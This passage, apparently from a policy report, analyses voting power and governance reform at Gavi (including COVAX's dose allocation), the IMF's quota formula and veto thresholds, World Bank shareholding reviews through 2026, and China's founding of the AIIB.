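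The Governance Committee set up a task force and then referred the requests to an outside evaluation of the Board. In March 2026 it agreed the terms for seeking a firm to carry out the evaluation. Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026) says that the evaluation should be more ambitious than earlier ones and examine whether the whole model still suits a changing global health system. It also aims to strengthen the participation of implementing countries "while maintaining an effective Board size". Committee members disagreed about whether the evaluation should seek to improve the present structure or consider entirely different ones.

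MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, judged Gavi fit for purpose overall but found its approach to accountability unclear.

Gavi's 2018 Statutes limit the Board to 30 members and require independent members to hold a third of the votes. The present 27 voting members are the most that both rules allow, because the next number divisible by three is 30, and the chief executive, who has no vote, would bring the total to 31. A new developing-country seat would therefore have to replace an existing one, unless the Board changed the limits. Amending the Statutes takes either consensus or the votes of two-thirds of all members, so absences and abstentions in a vote count against an amendment.

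The Governance Committee's chair, Omar Abdi, suggested leadership posts instead: more committee chairs from implementing countries, a new deputy chair for the programme committee, and perhaps a future Vice-Chair of the Board. These posts would give their holders influence over agendas and discussions, but no additional votes. A representative who becomes Vice-Chair stops speaking and voting for a constituency, and the alternate takes over. The Vice-Chair also leads the Governance Committee, which handles appointments, but has no vote there. Because the alternate may not step in on that committee, a country whose representative became Vice-Chair could lose a vote on it.

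The March discussion also illustrated the problem. At the start of the year the committee had three members from donor governments and two delegates from developing-country governments, Hamed Yaqoob Sheikh of Pakistan and Sylvain Yuma Ramazani of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. All three donor members attended the meeting in Evian, France, but neither delegate is on the attendance list. There may be ordinary reasons for this, but a committee seat does little for a country if its delegate cannot get to the meetings.

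### COVAX and the buyers who could go elsewhere

Gavi ordinarily deals with vaccines that rich countries already have in plenty, but during the Covid-19 pandemic it had to allocate vaccines that every country wanted at once. Gavi, CEPI and WHO set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for the whole world, with UNICEF handling much of the delivery. Donors paid for doses for 92 lower-income economies, while richer participants paid for their own. Pooling purchases was supposed to help both groups. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so rich countries could use COVAX as insurance in case the ones they had backed failed, and their purchases would increase poor countries' bargaining power.

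Gavi's Board had final responsibility for the purchasing arm. The self-financing participants had a council, and the 92 economies met with donors in another group, but both bodies could only advise. WHO and Gavi staff worked out who should receive which doses, and an independent expert group checked the results.

COVAX's allocation rule was based on population. Every participant was to receive doses at the same rate until it had enough for 20% of its people, roughly its health workers and those at highest risk. After that, COVAX would consider how badly the virus threatened each country. A population rule is easy to check and leaves little to bargain over. It also gave rich countries a reason to join, since a rule based on need might have put them last. But it ignored doses a country had obtained elsewhere. In 2021 the rule sent about half a million doses to the United Kingdom, whose direct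 orders from manufacturers far exceeded its needs. That autumn COVAX held an allocation round only for countries with few other sources of supply.

Joining COVAX did not stop rich participants from making their own deals, and many kept their place in the pool while buying most of their vaccines outside it. For a larger advance payment, they could also refuse a particular vaccine when COVAX offered it.

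COVAX had aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It reached almost that number two years late:

| Date | Total doses delivered |
|---|---|
| 24 February 2021 | 600,000 (the first shipment, to Ghana) |
| Late June 2021 | about 90 million |
| Early September 2021 | about 240 million |
| Mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| End of 2023 | almost 2 billion |

In June 2021 the Gavi Board approved money to help lower-income countries deliver the vaccines. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable* (2021) quotes the board's chair, José Manuel Barroso, pointing out that Africa had the lowest coverage in the world just as infections were surging again.

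People still disagree about why COVAX was so late. Gavi's leaders blamed events outside their control. Rich governments had bought up early supplies before COVAX had the cash to sign contracts, and from March 2021 India restricted exports from the Serum Institute, the manufacturer COVAX was counting on most. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières put more of the blame on COVAX's design. They argued that it depended too much on the goodwill of companies and rich governments, did too little to spread manufacturing to other countries, and gave the governments it was meant to serve too small a part in planning it. Later, some countries struggled to use donated doses that arrived at short notice and close to their expiry dates.

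These explanations are compatible. The export restrictions account for much of the shortage in mid-2021, but not for COVAX's dependence on one supplier. Early cash might have reduced that dependence by letting COVAX reserve doses from more companies, but most of the funding arrived after other buyers had reserved the earliest doses. Money was less of a constraint later, and at the end of 2025 Gavi still had $1.9 billion in the pool for pandemic vaccines.

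With more voting power on Gavi's Board, developing-country governments might have changed how COVAX divided the doses it had. For example, they might have insisted sooner that COVAX count the doses each country had bought elsewhere. But whatever the Board's voting rules, COVAX could not have obtained doses that manufacturers had already promised to other buyers.

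## Votes weighted by economic size at the IMF

The Global Fund and Gavi give each voting board member one vote, but a country's votes at the IMF depend mostly on its quota, or financial share. The quota also helps determine how much the country can borrow, and sets its share whenever the IMF creates special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that governments can exchange for hard currency. When the IMF created about $650 billion of SDRs in 2021, the United States received roughly $113 billion and Malawi less than $200 million.

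### The quota formula

The members agreed the present formula in 2008. It combines a country's share of the total for all members on four measures:

calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The IMF then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

GDP is a three-year average, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and so makes their economies look larger. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much a country's current receipts and net capital flows fluctuate around their trend, as a sign of how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets.

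Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) argue in the Boston University study *A Challenging Imperative* that two of these choices favour rich countries. Market exchange rates undervalue what poorer countries produce. The openness measure counts some flows more than once, because a car component that crosses several borders before final assembly is counted each time. It also includes trade between Belgium and the Netherlands but not between Texas and California.

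Variability is the only term in the IMF's quota formula meant to reflect a country's need for IMF financing, and it does so poorly. It measures swings in absolute amounts, not relative to the size of the economy, so a mild dip in Germany's exports can count for more than a collapse in Malawi's.

The exponent of 0.95 is the compression factor, which narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's weighted average is 2,000 times another's, its calculated share is only about 1,370 times as large.

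Governments use the shares calculated by the formula as a non-binding guide when they negotiate quotas, and they usually apply them only to newly created quotas, so old advantages fade slowly. China produces more than 18% of world output but has 6.08% of the votes, slightly less than Japan, which produces 3.5% of output and has 6.14%. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that following the formula strictly would raise China's voting share to 13.84% and lower that of the United States to 13.99%.

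### From quotas to votes

Each member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus its basic votes. Basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes, and the IMF divides them equally among its 191 members, which gives each about 1,450. For Malawi, a low-income country, and the United States, the sums are:

| | Malawi | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | SDR 138.8 million | SDR 82,994.2 million |
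| Votes from quota | 1,388 | 829,942 |
| Basic votes | about 1,450 | about 1,450 |
| Total votes | about 2,840 | about 831,400 |
| Voting share | 0.06% | 16.5% |

Basic votes double Malawi's total but barely change the US total. The United States therefore has only about 290 times as many votes as Malawi, although its quota is about 600 times as large.

Basic votes also help regions with many small states. Germany's quota is about as large as those of all the African countries together, according to Colodenco and colleagues. But Africa has 54 sets of basic votes to Germany's one, so it has roughly 7% of the votes and Germany has a little over 5%.

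When the IMF began, basic votes were about 11% of the total. Each member's basic votes stayed at 250 while quotas grew, so their share fell to about 2%. A reform agreed in 2008 then tripled basic votes and set their share of the total at a fixed percentage.

The 25 directors on the IMF's Executive Board cast most of these votes on behalf of member countries. A director who represents several countries casts all their votes together. Members added a director for sub-Saharan Africa in 2024. Governors, who are mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, vote only on the largest questions.

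### Decision thresholds and the American veto

The IMF has three main decision thresholds:

| Votes needed | Examples | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Approving a loan, recommending a quota increase to the governors | Half of those cast |
| 70% of all votes | Setting the interest rate on IMF loans, suspending a member's voting rights | More than 30% |
| 85% of all votes | Changing quotas, creating SDRs, selling gold, changing the number of directors | More than 15% |

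Amending the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, requires a double majority of 85% of the votes and three-fifths of the members. Seventy-seven small countries could therefore block an amendment even if they held only a few per cent of the votes, but they could not block a change in quotas.

As at the World Bank, the United States can block any decision that needs 85% of the votes, because all other members together hold only 83.5%. The threshold for amendments used to be 80%, and members raised it in the 1970s as the US share fell towards 20%.

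No other country has a veto, but groups of countries do. The euro area and the United Kingdom together hold more than 15% of the votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa have just over 14%, so adding Indonesia would be enough to give them a veto. Emerging and developing economies together have about 40%. This IMF category overlaps with LMICs but also includes richer countries such as Saudi Arabia. These economies could block decisions at the two higher thresholds if they voted together, but they cannot pass an ordinary decision without support from rich countries. The rich countries, with about 60%, can approve or refuse a loan on their own.

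The United States cannot use its veto to force a decision through. Its voting share is an imperfect guide to its influence on ordinary business. The Banzhaf index measures that influence by counting how often a member's vote would change the result. The veto matters most for decisions about voting power itself. "Veto power is used to protect veto power," said Paulo Nogueira Batista, a Brazilian economist and former IMF director quoted by Colodenco and colleagues.

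### Whether contributions should buy control

Members pay a quarter of any quota increase in SDRs or in other countries' currencies that the IMF specifies, and the rest in their own currency. The IMF can lend dollars or euros to a government in crisis, but it has little use for Malawian kwacha, so its lending depends on a minority of financially strong members. Borrowers that could outvote those members might set easy loan conditions and put repayment at risk.

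The economist Brock Blomberg and the political scientist Lawrence Broz have argued that creditor countries contribute more to the IMF when contributions buy control. If so, moving votes to borrowers would give them more say over a smaller pool of money and might leave them worse off.

The IMF's finances only partly support this argument. In late 2023 its members had committed about SDR 477 billion in quotas, which carry votes, and had also agreed to lend the IMF up to SDR 505 billion without gaining votes. Most of the lending commitments came through the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB), a standing set of credit lines from 40 governments and central banks. Japan provides 18.4% of the NAB, or about SDR 67 billion, but gets no extra votes on the Executive Board for it, even though the amount is more than twice its quota.

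Creditors still keep some control over this money. Any change to the NAB needs the consent of lenders with 85% of the credit, including each lender whose own commitment would change. These loans also have end dates, whereas quotas are permanent. A creditor may accept fewer votes if it can decide separately how long to lend, so weighted votes are not the only way to reassure creditors.

A country also cannot get more votes just by paying in more. Other members have to approve a larger quota by an 85% majority, and a large increase for China would reduce their shares. The argument that votes should reflect contributions supports a larger quota for China, but the governments that benefit most from weighted voting have little reason to apply it that way.

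One argument against weighting votes by economic size is that borrowing countries have little say in IMF programmes, although their citizens bear the consequences, which may include spending cuts, higher taxes or a weaker currency. The creditors normally get their money back with interest. Donors to the Global Fund never get theirs back, yet they accept only half of the votes, though the sums there are far smaller.

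Colodenco and colleagues point out that the countries most likely to need the IMF, because they have few other sources of finance, tend to have small quotas. A small quota limits both their influence on the conditions of a loan and the amount they can normally borrow. The quality of the advice they get may differ too. The Bretton Woods Project (2026) cites a recent evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which found differences between the advice given to advanced economies and that given to emerging, developing and low-income countries.

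Weighted voting was easier to defend when rich countries also borrowed. Britain took an IMF loan in 1976, and a creditor that expects to need help one day has a reason to keep the conditions bearable. The United States and Germany probably do not expect to need such help today. But the worry that recipients would vote money to themselves applies here too. The strongest conclusion from the borrowers' case is that they should be able to block harmful policies, which does not require a majority.

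### Quota reviews since 2010

The Articles require the governors to review quotas at least every five years. Colodenco and colleagues count 16 reviews since the IMF's creation, nine of which increased quotas.

The fourteenth review, agreed in 2010, doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries. The same package included an amendment under which members elect every director. Previously, the five largest members had appointed their own. The package took effect only on 26 January 2016, after the US Congress approved it in December 2015.

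The delay came partly from the members' decision to make the quota increase conditional on the amendment, which needed 85% of the votes. The increase itself needed consent only from members with 70% of quotas, which the others could have reached without the United States. The IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023) acknowledges that this condition effectively raised the threshold for the whole package to 85%.

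The fifteenth quota review ended in 2020 with no increase. In the sixteenth, members disagreed about the formula and how far to shift quota shares. In December 2023 they settled for raising every quota by 50%, which leaves their shares unchanged. Governors with 92.86% of the votes supported the increase. The United States must have been among them, because the other members together could not have reached that figure.

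The quota increase will bring total quotas to SDR 715.7 billion. Members designed it to replace borrowed money, so the IMF will be able to lend about as much as before. Quotas would rise from about half of the IMF's total resources to about 70%.

Before the increase can take effect, members with 85% of quotas must consent to their own increases, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The original deadline was 15 November 2024. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), 132 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented by 29 October 2025, including China, India, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. The United States holds about 17.4% of quotas, so the other members together can reach only about 82.6%. Lenders with 90% of the NAB must also agree to reduce their credit lines, and lenders with 83.9%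 had agreed, again without the United States.

In November 2025 the Executive Board moved the deadline to May 2026, and the IMF published another extension paper that month. The Bretton Woods Project reported that, as of April, the United States had still not ratified the increase. In October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was working to get Congress's approval, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

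The United States has for years held up a quota increase that it voted for and that does not reduce its voting share. It could have vetoed the increase in the 2023 vote, and Congress can still block it by withholding consent. The delay has done limited practical damage so far because most of the governments that lend to the IMF bilaterally have extended their loans. In late 2025 the IMF estimated the resulting drop in its lending capacity at about 2%.

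### The Diriyah principles and the seventeenth review

When the governors approved the 50% increase, they asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to changing quota shares by June 2025, including a new formula. The Board missed that date. In *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025), the G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates positions on the IMF and World Bank, noted the delay and supported a more modest plan to agree on general principles by April 2026.

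The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, named after a town near Riyadh and published by the IMF (2026). The International Monetary and Financial Committee, the group of ministers that steers the IMF, endorsed them on 17 April. There are eight. Several address the distribution of power directly:

- Changes in quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, protect the shares of the poorest members, and avoid "excessive change" for any member in a single review.
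- Voice and representation involve responsibilities as well as rights, including "effective support" for the IMF.
- Any change to the Executive Board should keep a regional balance and protect the representation of the poorest members, with the 2025 Board as the baseline.
- Members should carry out agreed quota and governance reforms in a timely manner.

The other principles are that the IMF should be well funded and rely mainly on quotas, that reforms should support its legitimacy and effectiveness, that change should be gradual and widely acceptable, and that the Managing Director should be chosen openly and on merit.

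Governments can interpret many of these principles differently. "Effective support" could mean that countries that lend voluntarily, as Japan does, deserve more votes. It could also be a criticism of members that agree to a quota increase and then fail to ratify it. The limit on change in a single review protects poor countries with falling shares, but it also protects the United States and Europe from having to give up share to China all at once. The principles set no figures, and their preamble states that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets the standards they set for it.

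The principles also say that decisions on reform should stay within the IMF's governing bodies. A year earlier, Colodenco and colleagues had recommended that developing countries build support for reform through the United Nations and the G20, a forum of large economies. Developing countries have a clear majority in the UN General Assembly, but the 85% threshold applies inside the IMF.

The seventeenth review was due to finish by 15 December 2025, but in April 2026 the G-24 (2026) was still calling for "timely and meaningful progress" on it. At the October 2026 meetings in Bangkok, Bessent said the IMF has enough resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needs more. He also said any shift in shares should reflect countries' positions in the world economy and follow a new formula.

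This position could delay a shift in quota shares for a long time. Governments normally shift shares by distributing new quotas unevenly, which they can't do if the IMF needs no new money. They could redistribute existing quotas instead, but some countries would have to accept smaller ones, which is much harder to agree on.

The Bangkok meetings seem to have produced neither a new formula nor a date for finishing the review. The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026) reported a committee statement mainly about wars, energy prices and debt. The committee's chair said that all members had agreed on its wording. The United States, the largest shareholder, had pressed for the statement to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", but compromised on "advanced intelligence technologies" because the text needed every member's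 agreement.

### Who would gain from reform

Whether poorer countries as a group have too few votes depends on how one measures their economies. Colodenco and colleagues, measuring output at purchasing power parity (PPP), write that emerging and developing economies produce 60% of world output and hold 40% of the votes. At market exchange rates, these countries produce only about 40% of world output, which is close to their voting share, although China has too few votes on either measure. PPP better reflects how much people produce and consume, while market rates are a better guide to how much a country can pay into an international fund. The choice of measure therefore depends partly on whether votes should reflect a country's stake or its ability to contribute.

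Poor countries and China also have different interests in reform. If members applied the current formula strictly, most of the gain would go to fast-growing Asian economies, above all China. The lowest-income countries would lose quota share, and sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would lose votes, because their economies have grown more slowly. The across-the-board increase of 2023, which critics condemned for changing nothing, was probably better for Malawi than a strict realignment.

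More basic votes would have the opposite effect. If basic votes make up a fraction *b* of the total, a member with quota share *q* has a voting share of

(1 − *b*) × *q* + *b*/191

Raising *b* helps a member only if its quota share is below 1/191, or about 0.52%. Most developing countries are below that line. China, at 6.4%, is far above it. If basic votes returned to about 11% of the total, their original level, the voting shares would change roughly as follows:

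| Member | Now | With basic votes at 11% |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.06% | 0.08% |
| Nigeria | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| United States | 16.5% | 15.5% |

The United States would keep its veto unless basic votes rose above about 14%. China's share would move further from what its economy would justify. Colodenco and colleagues therefore conclude that members would have to combine more basic votes with a larger quota for China, through either a new formula or a special increase.

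They judge proposals partly by political feasibility, which they define as leaving the United States and the euro area with their vetoes and not giving China one. On that definition, strict use of the present formula fails, since the United States would drop below 15%. They propose two alternatives:

| | Present formula | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| Part of GDP measured at PPP | 20% | 38% | 43% |
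| Openness | 30% | none | 15% |
| Variability | 15% | 15% | none |
| Reserves | 5% | none | none |
| Compression exponent | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.905 |

Both options give GDP more weight and measure much more of it at PPP, which favours developing countries. Their lower exponents also reduce the differences between countries more than the current formula does. Under Option A, a country whose weighted average is 2,000 times another's would have about 960 times its calculated share, compared with about 1,370 times today. Colodenco and colleagues prefer to drop openness altogether but doubt that members would accept this, so they offer Option B.

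Their test of feasibility is realistic, but it treats the present vetoes as fixed. The two options are therefore better evidence of what the United States and Europe might accept than of how a fair formula would divide votes. The authors acknowledge that pressure on the IMF's legitimacy could eventually persuade the countries with vetoes to give them up.

Some of the poorest countries would still have smaller quota shares. To compensate them, Colodenco and colleagues suggest protecting their shares and adding directors for sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. They also raise the possibility of separating the uses of quotas, so that access to loans and SDRs would depend on income and vulnerability while votes followed another rule. Malawi could then receive more emergency finance without any larger country giving up votes. But the Articles tie new SDRs to quotas, so changing how SDRs are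 allocated would need an amendment, which the United States could block.

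## Shareholding at the World Bank and its 2025 review

In 2016 the World Bank's members agreed on a formula for judging whether a country owns too many or too few of the Bank's shares. They issued new shares in 2018, then held two reviews that changed no member's votes. The second ended in April 2026 with the Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), a paper for the ministers who steer the Bank's work.

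### Shares and basic votes

Both reviews dealt mainly with the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the arm that lends to middle-income countries and to poorer ones that can afford to repay. Its 25 directors also oversee the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Their voting power differs between the two institutions, but IBRD shares determine the make-up of both boards.

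Each IBRD member has one vote per share plus an equal part of the basic votes, which make up 5.55% of the total. With 189 members, a country that owns *s*% of the shares has a voting share, in per cent, of

0.9445 × *s* + 5.55/189

Malawi owns 0.069% of the shares and so has about 0.095% of the votes. China owns 6.01% and has 5.71%.

*How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) describes how basic votes fell from more than 10% of the total in the 1940s to 2.8% as the number of shares grew. A reform that began in 2008 roughly doubled that percentage. It also moved votes to what the Bank calls developing and transition countries, a category that still includes South Korea and Singapore. The category's combined voting share was to rise from 42.6% to 47.19%.

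Some of that gain was then lost because several governments never bought the shares members had set aside for them, often for lack of parliamentary approval. IBRD shares cost money and, unlike IMF quotas, don't affect how much a country can borrow. By 2018 the group had fallen to 46.9%. That year's share issue increased the total number of shares by more than 20% but raised the group only to 47.4%.

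Directors seldom vote. The president, who chairs the Board, judges from the discussion whether there is a consensus. But the directors and staff whom Vestergaard and Wade interviewed stressed that everyone knows the voting shares and negotiates accordingly.

### The Dynamic Formula

The members' benchmark is called the Dynamic Formula:

calculated share = 0.80 × economic weight + 0.20 × contributions to IDA, then compressed

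Economic weight is GDP, measured with the same blend of market exchange rates and purchasing power parity as the IMF's formula. For contributions to IDA, the last three funding rounds count for 80% and earlier ones for 20%. As at the IMF, compression narrows the gap between the largest and smallest members.

Developing countries argued that the interest they pay on their loans should count as a contribution because it also supports the Bank's work. Most shareholders rejected this proposal, which would have raised the shares of the large borrowers.

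Country figures in the Development Committee's *2020 Shareholding Review* (2021) show how far actual shares were from the benchmark:

| Member | Share owned | Calculated share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 6.01% | 12.05% |
| India | 3.07% | 3.73% |
| Indonesia | 1.04% | 1.45% |
| Sweden | 0.91% | 1.36% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.77% | 1.12% |
| Belgium | 1.56% | 0.93% |
| Ethiopia | 0.066% | 0.117% |
| Malawi | 0.069% | 0.012% |

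The 2025 review repeated the exercise with newer data and found 45 members under-represented and 144 over-represented. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review*, the under-represented members include rich countries, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, as well as China and India.

### Why the formula cannot help most of the poorest

By this measure Malawi has almost six times as many shares as it should have. Its economy is tiny and it receives IDA money, so it scores close to zero on both parts of the formula, which does not count population, poverty or dependence on the Bank. In 2020 a few larger low-income countries, such as Ethiopia and Sudan, had fewer shares than the formula would give them, but most had more. Low-income countries together hold about 2% of the votes, and following the formula strictly would leave most of them with less.

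Members agreed on a safeguard against this in the Lima Principles of 2015, which govern the reviews:

- Members review shareholding every five years, using a dynamic formula.
- Realignments should aim for an "equitable balance of voting power".
- All voices matter, members decide by consensus where possible, and everyone has basic votes.
- The smallest poor countries should not have their voting power diluted.
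- Shareholding brings responsibilities as well as rights, and all members have an interest in the Bank's finances and top credit rating.

The safeguard is meant to preserve the voting share of every low-income country, and of lower-middle-income countries with less than 0.4%, when other members receive new shares. In 2018, 68 countries kept their voting share unchanged. The promise predates the Lima Principles and has not always been kept. In the second phase of the 2008–2010 reform, low-income countries as a group lost votes despite repeated assurances that they would not.

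Even when it works, the safeguard only stops a poor country's voting share from falling. It also makes a realignment harder to agree on, because if China gains and the poorest countries cannot lose, the share must come from rich countries and over-represented middle-income ones, whose votes are needed to approve the change. In October 2025 the G-24 asked for the review to address under-representation and uphold the safeguard, which amounts to asking those countries to give up the voting share that both would require.

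### Three ways to move votes

The directors considered 17 simulations:

| Method | Amounts tested | Possible recipients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares (10 simulations) | 30,000 to 250,000 | All members, under-represented members or developing countries | Too little support to reach 75% of votes |
| Unallocated shares (6) | 5,000 to 30,000 | Under-represented developing countries, the smallest poor countries or both | Postponed |
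| More basic votes (1) | From 5.55% to 8% of all votes | Every member equally | Too little support to reach 85% of votes |

Issuing new shares is the usual way to correct under-representation. No member can block an issue alone, but the United States and Japan together have 22.7% of the votes and could do so with one more sizeable shareholder, such as Germany or Italy. Small numbers of shares can have large political effects. The IBRD would have about 2.78 million shares if members bought all those on offer. China, which received 60,265 shares in 2018, would need only about 33,000 more to draw level with Japan.

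Raising basic votes would do more for the poorest, because it ignores the formula. At 8%, the results would be roughly:

| | Now | With basic votes at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.095% | 0.106% |
| All low-income countries | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| China | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| United States | 15.9% | 15.5% |

The gain is small, and the United States would keep its veto over amendments to the Bank's treaty. Fear of losing the veto therefore cannot explain why this particular proposal failed, although a government might worry that one increase would lead to another. The Development Committee's paper reports support for considering the idea but does not say how much. Support might have been anything up to 84%, since an amendment needs 85% and the United States can block one by itself.

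The unallocated shares are ones that members could have bought after 2018 but did not. According to the Development Committee's *2025 Shareholding Review* (2025), 13.33% of the IBRD shares from the 2018 increase, or about 66,000, were still unsold in September 2025. In one simulation, the smallest poor countries received 20,000 shares. Dividing that number equally among the 68 countries protected in 2018 would give each nearly 300, and Malawi would gain almost as much as from the increase in basic votes, without any amendment.

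But Malawi would have to pay for its shares. Directors had already heard that tight budgets and a complicated procedure were keeping some countries from buying the shares they were entitled to. In 2018, China took about 97% of the shares that other countries had not bought. Directors decided to wait until after the final purchase deadline, 16 April 2026, to deal with any leftover shares.

### The 2020 review

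The 2020 review had a similar outcome. It found 43 members under-represented, and the ten furthest below their benchmark were all developing or transition countries. The 2018 share issue had brought 32 under-represented countries closer to their calculated shares, but by 2020 economic growth and other changes had left 28 of them further away than before the issue.

Eleven constituencies with 50.8% of the votes wanted to close the review without change. Six, with 21.7%, wanted to keep looking for a solution, and the rest took no clear position. Opponents of change argued that it was too soon after 2018 and that countries were still buying their shares.

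A reform proposal in 2020 would have failed even under simple majority rule, so the 75% threshold was not what stopped reform. The threshold may have mattered more in 2026, at least for basic votes. Lowering it would help only if countries holding most of the votes already supported change, and rich countries hold most of the votes.

### Rivalry with China

Vestergaard and Wade attribute the stalemate mainly to geopolitics. They argue that the United States will accept only a marginal increase in China's votes, and that Japan refuses to fall behind China. One of their informants said Japan "would rather sink to the bottom of the sea". They add that the United States also prefers to have Japan in second place because Japan usually votes with it.

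France and the United Kingdom could lose their seats on the World Bank's Board if shareholding changed. The Bank's founding treaty lets the five largest shareholders each appoint a director. When China moved up to third place in 2010, France and the United Kingdom tied for fifth, and the Board let both keep their seats as a temporary measure, which it later extended. If shares followed economic weight, India would enter the top five and Germany would be the only European country left there.

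Much of this account rests on anonymous interviews, but the figures are consistent with it. The formula does not call for the United States to have fewer shares, so its resistance probably has more to do with what China would gain. Despite this rivalry, China gained 1.26 percentage points in 2018, as part of a package that also gave the Bank more capital. Governments that disliked one part of the package had a reason to accept the whole, but the later reviews included no such package.

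Vestergaard and Wade also blame a rule in the Bank's treaty that gives each member the right to buy enough of any new shares to keep its existing percentage. But members can agree to waive this right, and 92 countries ended up with smaller percentages in 2018.

### The case for the present shares

Members that oppose a realignment can appeal to the fifth Lima principle. The IBRD borrows from investors at low interest rates because financially strong governments back it, and its own borrowers benefit from those rates. As at the IMF, governments with less control might supply less capital, and loans could then become more expensive for the countries that reform was supposed to help. IDA depends even more directly on the goodwill of donors.

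This is a good argument for giving weight to contributions, but a weaker one for the current distribution. The Dynamic Formula already rewards contributions to IDA, and it still gives China twice its present share and Saudi Arabia less than half of its own. A better argument for waiting, which held until April 2026, is that members had not yet paid for all the shares from the last increase, so nobody knew exactly what needed correcting.

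The principles do not specify whether an equitable balance or financial responsibility should prevail when the two conflict, and they do not define "equitable". Some members compare countries one by one, which favours China and India. Others compare developed with developing countries as groups, which could justify more votes for countries that are over-represented under the formula.

### Britain's call for more votes for the poorest

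Chapman (2025), then Britain's development minister, pointed out in *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025, Development Committee plenary* that 24 low-income countries owned 1.4% of the World Bank's shares while the six largest shareholders owned 40%. Chapman asked for more voting power for the countries that rely on the Bank most. The UK government's *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2025 Annual Meetings, Development Committee* (2025) called the review "a moment for real change".

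Six months later, in *World Bank Group and International Monetary Fund 2026 Spring Meetings* (2026), the UK government described the agreed measures as modest. It acknowledged that the smallest shareholders would get no extra votes under the formula and that basic votes can rise only through an amendment. It wants members to prepare a larger package before the next review, in 2030.

Britain would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of voting power if basic votes rose to 8%, whereas it could lose its own seat on the Board if votes were realigned in favour of India. Raising basic votes is a reasonable proposal even though Britain would give up little. Because it does little for China, it avoids the rivalry that has held up everything else, and it might be the easiest change in votes to agree on if the United States did not object.

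### Changes that left votes alone

While the discussion of shares stalled, directors agreed on other ways to strengthen the "voice" of borrowing countries. The measures had to leave the overall budget unchanged:

- training for directors and their advisers
- five more places, making 35, on a programme that brings officials from borrowing countries to work at the Bank for six months
- a permanent research analyst for each constituency of 20 or more countries
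- a Board working group on low-income countries
- regular informal meetings between senior managers and the directors who represent low-income countries, with a contact person in each manager's office
- a written version of the improvements made to the selection of the president in 2023, when the Bank asked the candidate for a statement of vision
- better access to Development Committee meetings for the largest constituencies, and earlier speaking slots for borrowing countries
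- partnerships with think tanks in developing countries

The working group may prove the most useful of these. Donors and borrowers discuss low-income countries when they negotiate IDA's funding, but the Board had no regular forum for considering how its other policies affect them. However, the group can only persuade, so the directors with most of the votes can leave policies unchanged if they disagree with it.

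Other proposals lacked support. Some directors wanted another seat for sub-Saharan Africa, but the Board had agreed by September 2025 not to recommend expanding beyond 25 seats. Three more proposals would have needed an amendment: a second alternate director for the largest constituencies, elections for every Board seat, and a double majority for choosing the president.

The Bank's president has always been an American. By an informal understanding, European governments support the American candidate for the Bank and the United States supports the European candidate for the IMF. Under a double majority rule, which several other development banks use, a candidate would need the support of most member countries as well as most of the votes. Rich countries have most of the votes but are a minority of the members, so they could no longer choose a president on their own, and borrowers could not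 do so either.

The proposal needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block a rule that would weaken its hold on the presidency. Vestergaard and Wade report that after one western director published an article in favour of double majorities at the Bank, officials at home reprimanded the director and asked why anyone would want to upset the Americans.

### Bangkok, October 2026

The Bank had promised governors an update before the annual meetings in Bangkok on the unallocated shares, the voice measures and preparations for 2030. The meetings seem to have ended without a decision on the shares. Ministers' other business there included *Private Capital Mobilization and Jobs* (2026), a Development Committee discussion paper on attracting private investment to developing countries.

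The G-24 asked for more inclusive representation in global institutions, but the specific change in voting power it wanted was at the IMF. Its requests to the World Bank concerned lending, guarantees and the fight against poverty, according to the summary in allAfrica's *Les pays en développement réclament un financement plus adapté aux défis mondiaux* (2026).

Any agreement on shares would also have been hard to announce. The Development Committee has not issued a consensus statement since 2022 because its members cannot agree on how to describe Russia's invasion of Ukraine (McNair, 2026, *What happened at the most important gathering of global finance chiefs?*).

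### Banks founded by dissatisfied members

Countries that cannot get more votes at existing banks can set up their own. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members. In 2013, the US Congress had not yet approved the 2010 IMF reform, and China had less than 5% of the votes at the World Bank. At the AIIB it has a little over a quarter, enough to block major decisions, which need three-quarters of the votes.

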